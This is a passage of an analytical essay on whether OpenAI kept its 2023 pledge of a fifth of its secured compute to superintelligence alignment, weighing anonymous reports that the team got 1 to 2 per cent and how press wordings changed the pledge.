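| Figure | None; OpenAI often refused requests for "a fraction" of the promised compute | Never close to 20 per cent | 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute |
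| Documents about the compute | None in the passages others have quoted | None | None in the passages others have quoted |
| OpenAI's response | None in the passages others have quoted | No reply | Disputes that it reserved better hardware for profit-making work |

The claims became more precise over time, but the type of evidence hardly changed. All three reports relied on people describing what they had seen or heard, and nobody has publicly made the 1 to 2 per cent claim under their own name.

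As far as the published accounts show, the compute figure comes from interviews rather than from the hundreds of pages of internal documents that the New Yorker obtained. Tech Brew describes two main sets of documents, Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs its rival Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so notes from his time there can't cover a promise made in 2023. Sutskever's memos were part of the case for firing Altman in November 2023, so they could cover at most the first four and a half months of the pledge.

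The New Yorker's main advantage over the earlier reports is that its reporters took more time and gave OpenAI more chance to answer. Farrow told Remnick, who was interviewing him and another of the magazine's writers, that the two had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and that he himself had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. OpenAI therefore had a better opportunity to correct this story than it apparently had with Kahn's.

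OpenAI did contest other points in the article. One was an allegation that it had wrongly recorded a board member, Holden Karnofsky, as abstaining in a vote on its corporate structure when he had voted against. OpenAI replied that several employees remembered him abstaining, and it gave the reporters the minutes. On compute, the company disputed the researchers' explanation of who got the better hardware, but in the quoted passage it neither denied the 1 to 2 per cent figure nor offered a document to rebut it.

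OpenAI may have had good reasons not to give a magazine its GPU budgets, which competitors would like to see. But it could have denied the figure without revealing them, so its silence on that point is modest evidence that the four people were roughly right.

### Whether the sources are independent

The three reports had between six and eleven anonymous sources on the team's compute, counting Kahn's half-dozen as six. There were eleven if each person spoke to only one outlet, and six if TechCrunch's source and the New Yorker's four all spoke to Kahn too. Some overlap is likely because the team had about 25 members, although some of the sources may have worked with the team without being members. Leike could be one of the New Yorker's four but was probably not one of Kahn's six, since Kahn wrote that five of them backed up Leike's account.

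Even eleven different people would not necessarily have made eleven separate observations. Calculating the percentage requires both the team's compute and the company's total. Ordinary team members would have known the first fairly well from their daily work, but they may have learned the second from a budget that Leike showed them or from a figure going around the office. In that case, they could all have been repeating the same calculation, which would be a problem if it began as someone's guess rather than the actual budget.

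The figure had also appeared in print earlier, in 2024, when one of Kahn's sources gave "1% or 2% for the first three years" as an example of a schedule OpenAI might have had in mind. The match may be a coincidence. The source may instead have known that the team was getting 1 to 2 per cent and wondered whether a back-loaded schedule could explain it, in which case the example reflects the real figure. Or people who read Kahn's article may later have remembered a hypothetical number as a measurement. This last explanation is plausible because the New Yorker's sources may have been recalling budgets from more than two years earlier, though I would guess that four people close to the team would remember roughly how little it had.

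The pressures on these people changed between 2024 and 2026. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their equity, but OpenAI has since said that it released former staff from non-disparagement agreements. Many still have a financial interest in the company. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who sought to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Sutskever testified that his shares were worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

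This gives former staff a reason to keep quiet, and it makes a critic who speaks anyway somewhat more credible. The effect is probably small for the compute pledge, because a few paragraphs about a team OpenAI closed in 2024 were unlikely to do much to the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. By contrast, a lawsuit that could have changed who controls OpenAI was a real threat to that value.

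The sources also had reasons to overstate the shortfall. The team's members had lost a project they cared about and may best remember the quarter when they received the least compute. Leike, the only named witness, works for a competitor, Anthropic, which he joined soon after leaving OpenAI. However, he had complained about compute before he moved, and his public remarks in both 2024 and 2026 were milder than the anonymous sources' accounts.

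Farrow told Remnick that rivals had tried hard to feed the reporters damaging stories about Altman's private life. Some of the material came from intermediaries of Elon Musk. The reporters spent months on the most serious allegation, found no evidence for it and wrote that it appeared to be untrue. This makes them less likely to have printed a rival's claim about GPUs without checking it. Remnick also disclosed that the New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, has a business deal with OpenAI, which if anything gave the magazine a reason to be gentle.

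### What 1 to 2 per cent would mean for the pledge

Suppose again that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. A team with 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute would get 1 to 2 units a year, or 2 to 4 if capacity had doubled. The even schedule, the least demanding one that starts properly in the first year, requires 5 units a year. The schedule that gives the team a fifth of the base each year requires 20. So if the four people were right, the team was behind on both schedules, and on the second it was getting at most a fifth of what it was owed, even if capacity had doubled.

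The back-loaded schedule would survive, because it leaves 14 to 17 of its 20 units for the fourth year.

A constant share would also have provided more compute as OpenAI grew. If capacity had doubled every year and the team had kept 1 to 2 per cent throughout, it would have received 15 to 30 units over the four years, compared with 20 in both the even and the back-loaded schedules. If capacity had tripled every year, the total would have been 40 to 80 units, and 80 is a full fifth of the July 2023 base for four years. OpenAI could therefore have given the team little compute in its first year, never raised its share, and arguably still delivered the promised total by July 2027. Most of the compute would have come at the end, when sceptics expected OpenAI's growth to make the pledge look smallest.

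OpenAI closed the team after ten and a half months. At 1 to 2 per cent, and ignoring growth, the team had by then received at most 9 per cent of the smallest total, and the group that most people expected to receive the rest no longer existed.

OpenAI can now defend the pledge as back-loaded only if other researchers took over the claim to the compute. The company had moved the Superalignment researchers to other groups, and if they went on studying how to align much smarter systems, their GPUs could count towards the pledge. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, published about two weeks after the resignations, found some merit in this arrangement, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority.

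The reorganisation also broke up the group best placed to notice if the compute didn't arrive. All three reports concern the period when the team existed. I know of no comparable testimony about the years since, when most of the compute would have been due on the reading of the pledge most favourable to OpenAI.

The New Yorker's reporting contains one small hint about those years. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI does publish alignment research and the representative may not have recognised the term. But if the company had been saving up a fifth of its 2023 compute for superintelligence alignment, the representative might have been expected to know which researchers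 to contact.

### "Never realistic" and "continuing to uphold"

Murati's reported remark fits badly with the back-loaded schedule. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, she could have told Leike to wait. The plan would also have been realistic, because if capacity doubled every year, OpenAI could have delivered 17 units in the fourth year with about 2 per cent of its compute. The commitment looks unrealistic only to someone who thinks it means giving up a fifth of the company's GPUs almost immediately.

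According to the New Yorker, Murati told Leike that the promise could not be kept. That is also hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter to the senators. On 31 July 2024, while Murati was still chief technology officer, he wrote that OpenAI was continuing to uphold the commitment. Both could have been sincere if Murati was talking about a fifth of OpenAI's compute for one team and Kwon about safety work across the whole company. But Kwon also wrote that the company-wide meaning had always been the intention. If Murati had shared that understanding, she could simply have told Leike that other teams were getting the compute.

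Her answer may have been longer than the paraphrase, and she may have mentioned other teams. If the New Yorker has it right, though, at least one senior OpenAI executive thought the pledge was a mistake while the company was publicly standing by it. This damages the company's position more than the 1 to 2 per cent figure does. A small share in the first year is compatible with some readings of the pledge, but the executive's belief that it was never achievable is hard to reconcile with OpenAI working towards it.

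Altman's comments to the New Yorker suggest a third position. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him defending his changing commitments in general. He said that some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what they think and sticks to it, but that things in AI change extremely quickly. That would be a reasonable explanation for dropping the pledge, and some people would accept it, but OpenAI has never said that it dropped the pledge.

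### The records that would settle it

An outsider could settle most of the dispute about the team with its compute allocation and the company's total for each of the four quarters in which the team probably had a budget. This data would confirm or refute the 1 to 2 per cent figure and resolve the disagreement among Kahn's sources about when the trouble began.

The clusters' job logs, unlike the budgets, would show what the team actually used, because they normally record who ran each job, on how many GPUs and for how long. They would also show how much of the team's work ran on the oldest cluster. To find out whether managers singled the team out, an investigator would need every team's flex requests and the answers to them.

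None of this would reveal what OpenAI had promised. The best evidence would be drafts of the July 2023 announcement and messages between the people who approved it, especially any that mention a schedule or which teams would share the compute. A spreadsheet from that month showing 1 or 2 per cent in the first three years and a large figure in the fourth would vindicate the company almost completely. If nobody made such a plan, people thought of the back-loaded schedule later. To judge the pledge as a whole, an investigator would also need the July 2023 base for the 20 per cent and the alignment spending of every group since the team closed.

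OpenAI could release much of this without giving away commercial secrets, because it would only need to publish percentages, and Friar has already disclosed the company's total capacity. An outside auditor could check the percentages against the logs. Leike told Filan in 2023 that audits of an AI company's models have to be independent of the company, because "it's so easy to convince yourself of all kinds of things" that you have an incentive to believe. The same reasoning applies to deciding which GPU hours count as safety research.

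Without OpenAI's cooperation, the most likely way to get the budgets is through a court. Musk's lawsuit made Brockman's private journal public, along with text messages and emails, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board about Altman. But Musk's complaint was that Altman and Brockman had turned a nonprofit into a moneymaking business behind his back, so how OpenAI divided its GPUs between teams was at most a side issue. In May 2026 the judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Getting the budgets would probably take a case about the pledge itself.

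## How the pledge became a standard example of a broken safety promise

Most people who know about the 20 per cent pledge probably read about it in one sentence of a news story or essay. These sentences rarely match OpenAI's announcement. Depending on what the writer left out, they describe a promise that is many times larger, due much sooner or meant for a different recipient.

### The wordings from 2023 to 2026

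Reporters began to drop the limit to compute "secured to date" as soon as OpenAI made the pledge. The South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI from 'going rogue'* kept a muddled form of the limit in the text, but the headline was about "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power". People Matters' *OpenAI reinforces funding to safeguard ChatGPT AI against potential 'rogue' behaviour* reported that the company planned to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing power over the next four years, but gave no date for measuring the total. Tech Monitor wrote of OpenAI's "current compute power", which keeps the date but leaves out chips on order.

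Press coverage began describing the team as the recipient of the compute almost as quickly. Later that month, Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece for The Information, that the company would dedicate 20 per cent of its compute resources "to its superalignment team". These simpler versions appeared before anyone had accused OpenAI of breaking the pledge, so critics did not invent them to make a breach look worse.

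Kahn's May 2024 article describes the pledge both carefully and loosely. In the body, he quoted the pledge with its four-year period and referred to "then-available" resources and compute secured "as of July 2023". The photo caption describes OpenAI as committing "20% of its computing resources", and the headline is just as loose. Many people see only an article's headline and picture, so the loose version probably reached more people.

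Quartz's summary of the story mentioned the four years but not the date. It also left out the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source had suggested, which was the schedule most helpful to OpenAI. Quartz kept the word "reportedly" but blamed the team's difficulties on "shifting investment", as if OpenAI had given the team the compute and then moved it elsewhere. Kahn's sources said the team never had it.

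After the team closed, The Blaze wrote in *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* that the promised compute "never manifested". It cited TechCrunch, whose source had said only that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of that compute. In April 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI had pledged "a fifth of its computing power" to the team. The table compares how these writers described the pledge.

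| Source | Share of what | Keeps the July 2023 limit | Gives the four years | For whom or what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023, longer wording | "the compute we've secured to date" | Yes | Yes | Superintelligence alignment |
| South China Morning Post, headline, July 2023 | "OpenAI's compute power" | No | No | Stopping AI from "going rogue" |
| Tech Monitor, on the launch | "its current compute power" | Mostly | No | The alignment problem |
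| People Matters, on the launch | Its computing power | No | Yes | The same problem |
| Shapira, July 2023 | Its compute resources | No | No | The team |
| Kahn, photo caption, May 2024 | "its computing resources" | No | No | Controlling the most dangerous AI |
| Kahn, text, May 2024 | "then-available computing resources" | Mostly | Yes | The team's effort |
| Quartz, May 2024 | Its computing power | No | Yes | The team's effort |
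| The Blaze, after the team closed | The company's compute resources | No | No | The team |
| Tech Brew, April 2026 | "its computing power" | No | No | The team |

### What each change does to the alleged breach

Leaving out the date makes the promise sound bigger than it was, and the exaggeration grows as OpenAI does. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, a fifth of the company's compute was equivalent to 20,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 340,000 two years later, 17 times as many. The omission hardly mattered in May 2024, when OpenAI had not grown much since the pledge. But someone who reads "a fifth of its computing power" in 2026 and pictures the company as it is now will greatly overestimate what was promised. Tech Brew dated the pledge to "mid-2023", which helps a careful reader.

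Reports that mention the four years but omit the July 2023 cutoff are further from the original pledge than reports that omit both. In the earlier example with made-up units, a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 20 or 80 units over the whole period, depending on the schedule. People Matters and Quartz described a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for four years, which came to 300 units. Mentioning the four years made the pledge sound as if it also covered any compute OpenAI bought before July 2027.

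Leaving out the pledge's four-year period mostly affects how far behind OpenAI seems. The New Yorker's sources said the team had 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. If OpenAI owed the team the full 20 per cent from the first day, the team got 90 to 95 per cent less than it was due. If OpenAI owed 5 per cent a year over the four years, the team got 60 to 80 per cent less, ignoring growth. OpenAI would be well behind in both cases, but a gap of 3 or 4 percentage points would have made a much weaker headline than one of 18 or 19.

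Tech Monitor's "current" and Kahn's "then-available" understate the pledge in OpenAI's favour, because Leike had counted purchase orders in the total. If, hypothetically, orders made up half of that total, these wordings would halve the amount promised.

If OpenAI pledged the compute to the Superalignment team, any shortfall is final, because the company closed the team in May 2024. If it pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, it has until July 2027 to make up any shortfall.

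The Blaze's subheading refers to "promised funding", but OpenAI had promised the team computing power, not a sum of money, and Kahn's sources complained about GPUs. Readers might therefore count salaries or the $10 million grants programme towards the pledge, though neither would have given the team more compute. Windows Central changed the pledge's meaning the most by replacing Altman's "at least" with "up to", because OpenAI could hardly break a promise worded that way.

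### What writers used it to prove

The day after Kahn's article came out, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2024), appeared on the legal site Lawfare. Salib treated the 20 per cent pledge as evidence that OpenAI had once been serious about safety, because computing power is its main expense and the commitment was therefore "not a trivial" one. He did not mention Kahn's findings. In his view, OpenAI had gone wrong by closing the team.

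Salib argued that OpenAI had long described its own goal as dangerous and had taken steps that only made sense if it believed this, including giving a nonprofit board control over the business, creating the Superalignment team and pledging the compute. Then the safety-minded directors lost their seats, and the team's leaders and other safety staff left. Salib reasoned that people who think AI could be catastrophic would give up jobs at the leading company only if it had clearly stopped supporting safety work. He considered whether the team might have become obsolete, but rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. He concluded that either OpenAI had turned against safety, or the pledge and everything like it had been "bizarre pieces of performance art".

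The weakest step in Salib's argument is the claim about why people leave. Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive and failed, which was reason enough to go. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he could leave OpenAI without giving up alignment research. Salib also left out the word "sometimes" when quoting Leike, which made an occasional shortage of compute seem constant.

Kahn's reporting complicates the choice Salib offered. If the shortage was there from the start, as one source said, OpenAI did not turn against safety, at least on compute. But the pledge was not necessarily made for show either. Leike seems to have meant it, while the executives who controlled the GPUs may never have regarded it as binding.

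Two months later, five senators used the pledge more narrowly, asking OpenAI to answer a question about it. The next obvious occasion to cite it was June 2025, when two watchdog groups published a large collection of complaints about the company. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) announced the collection as an investigation drawing on hundreds of sources.

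Yet the front page of *The OpenAI Files* (2025), by the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, does not mention the 20 per cent pledge. It illustrates OpenAI's broken promises mainly with the company's corporate structure, comparing what OpenAI said in 2019 about putting its mission ahead of investors' returns with its December 2024 plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a public purpose. A similar comparison would be hard to make for the compute pledge, because OpenAI has never published a statement giving it up. The closest thing to a later statement for comparison is Kwon's letter, which claims that the company is keeping the pledge.

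Fortune's own article on the collection, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), also omits the pledge. It covers Altman's firing, the doubts Murati and Sutskever had expressed about him, and Leike's line about "shiny products". It does not mention compute, although Fortune had published the exclusive on the pledge thirteen months earlier. Leike's phrase seems to have spread more widely than the 20 per cent figure, probably because a writer can quote it without explaining GPUs or relying on anonymous sources.

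The New Yorker's investigation revived the 20 per cent figure in April 2026 and gave a second figure to compare it with. Tech Brew presented the two together under the label "Safety on paper only". By then the pledge was one item in a list, along with a board that Altman's allies had filled, a company charter that insiders said no longer guided its behaviour, and an inquiry into the allegations behind his firing that ended without a written report. The pledge was used as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards existed mainly as statements, and it supports that claim better than it supports an argument about any particular risk.

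Tech Brew also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Kwon had already widened the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company. If safety-adjacent work also counts, OpenAI could probably meet the pledge however little it spent on alignment research.

### The trial and OpenAI's commitments of 2026

The pledge does not appear to have come up at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026, going by press accounts, although two of the witnesses had a connection to it. Sutskever had co-written it, and Murati had reportedly told Leike that it was never realistic. Reporters wrote about what the two said of Altman's honesty, the attempt to remove him and the value of Sutskever's shares. Someone may have asked about compute without any journalist thinking the answer worth reporting.

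OpenAI's critics drew other points from the case. *OpenAI Report Card* used documents from the lawsuit to accuse the company of self-dealing, citing OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director held personal stakes. On safety, the site listed Superalignment as the first of four teams that OpenAI had dissolved in about two years, followed by AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Team closures are easier to document than GPU allocations because OpenAI usually has to tell people when it closes a team.

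In August 2026 OpenAI put a 20 per cent figure on its new safety monitoring, but press coverage did not always connect it to the old pledge. Constantin's article had the number in its headline but did not mention the compute pledge. It quoted Helen Toner, who was on the board that fired Altman, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom. Toner thought slowing down should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not a delay of fixed length. Freedman thought the effort looked genuine but that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

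The closest parallel to the compute pledge came that autumn. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but on 16 November the company announced narrower access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

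OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". This resembles the back-loaded reading of the compute pledge, in which little is provided at first and more is supposed to follow. OpenAI has been a bit more specific this time, because it and Transluce, another assessor, intend to do a second round with broader access in early 2027.

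Von Arx and thezvi did not need the 2023 pledge to make their criticism. Outsiders could compare Altman's promise from two months earlier with the terms as soon as OpenAI announced them, and an employee without Slack clearly does not have an employee's access. With the compute pledge, ten months passed before anyone said publicly that the team was short of GPUs.

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, gave a similar account in a post that thezvi reproduced. He wrote that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given that Altman had already publicly promised the access, nobody had a good answer. Leike's team had been in a similar position, applying for GPUs that OpenAI had announced it was dedicating to their work. Balesni is not a neutral source on a company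 that fired him, but he gave his account under his own name, unlike Kahn's six sources.

### Why people remember this promise

OpenAI has made many vaguer promises about safety. In May 2024 Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed to keep elevating its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. No reporter could establish that it had failed to do this, because nobody agreed on what would count as failure. With the compute pledge, a journalist could put 20 per cent next to a smaller number, and readers could see the shortfall without further explanation. OpenAI had not published the total from which the 20 per cent would be drawn, but the percentage seemed complete without it.

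I think naming a team mattered even more, because the witnesses came from that team. About 25 people knew roughly how many GPUs they could use and had read a public statement suggesting they would get far more. If OpenAI had promised the compute to "safety efforts happening across our company", as Kwon later put it, no group would have had reason to think its own share was missing, because each would have seen only its own part of the total and nobody was adding up the parts.

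The team also had a clear beginning and end, which gave reporters an obvious time to publish and a simple outcome to report. Salib could treat the pledge as abandoned because the team was gone, without any evidence about GPUs. If OpenAI had kept a small, poorly supplied Superalignment team, its members would have had more to lose by talking, and reporters would have had less reason to ask. Instead, one of the two people who had announced the pledge resigned and complained about compute under his own name, which made the anonymous accounts much easier to believe.

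This helps explain why people cite the pledge when they argue about whether OpenAI means what it says. They cite it less when they judge a particular commitment, as with the evaluators, because they usually have something newer and more exact to compare.

### Whether the shorthand is fair

The best defence of "OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its compute and never delivered" is that the company described the pledge just as loosely. Leike told Filan about "20% of OpenAI's compute" in July 2023, and Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI would allocate at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources". The announcement's first paragraph introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence. OpenAI could have corrected the loose versions at any time by publishing what the 20 per cent was a share of and when the team would receive it, and it can't reasonably expect a newsletter to be more exact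 than its chief executive was.

The omitted details also make little difference to the account of what happened to the team. If the New Yorker's sources were right, the team was far behind on compute on either base, unless most of it was due in the fourth year. Correcting the base would have added a clause to the sentence without changing the conclusion about those ten months.

The case against the shorthand concerns the period since the team closed. The pledge's four years have not ended, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute other groups have used on superintelligence alignment in that time. By 2026 the company could have supplied everything it originally promised with a small part of its computing capacity. Saying flatly that OpenAI broke the pledge treats this period as settled, when there is almost no evidence about it either way. The loose wording also gives no date, so it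 suggests that OpenAI still owes a fifth of all its compute, which it did not promise in 2023.

The shorthand can also make anonymous testimony look like an established fact. Quartz wrote "reportedly" and Tech Brew attributed the 1 to 2 per cent figure to the New Yorker, but Goldman dropped the attribution within two days of Kahn's article. OpenAI has never confirmed any figure for the team.

The example also makes the failure look simpler than it was. Someone who hears only that the company promised a fifth and gave 1 or 2 per cent will probably conclude that it lied. Kahn's source described a company that had never worked out what the 20 per cent meant, and Murati's reported remark suggests that senior people disagreed about whether it was possible. That is a different fault from lying, though not much of an excuse, since OpenAI chose to announce the number.

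Calling the pledge a broken promise is fair as a description of how OpenAI treated the Superalignment team, but too strong as a verdict on the pledge itself. An accurate summary is that OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligence, and the team leading that work reportedly got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's total.
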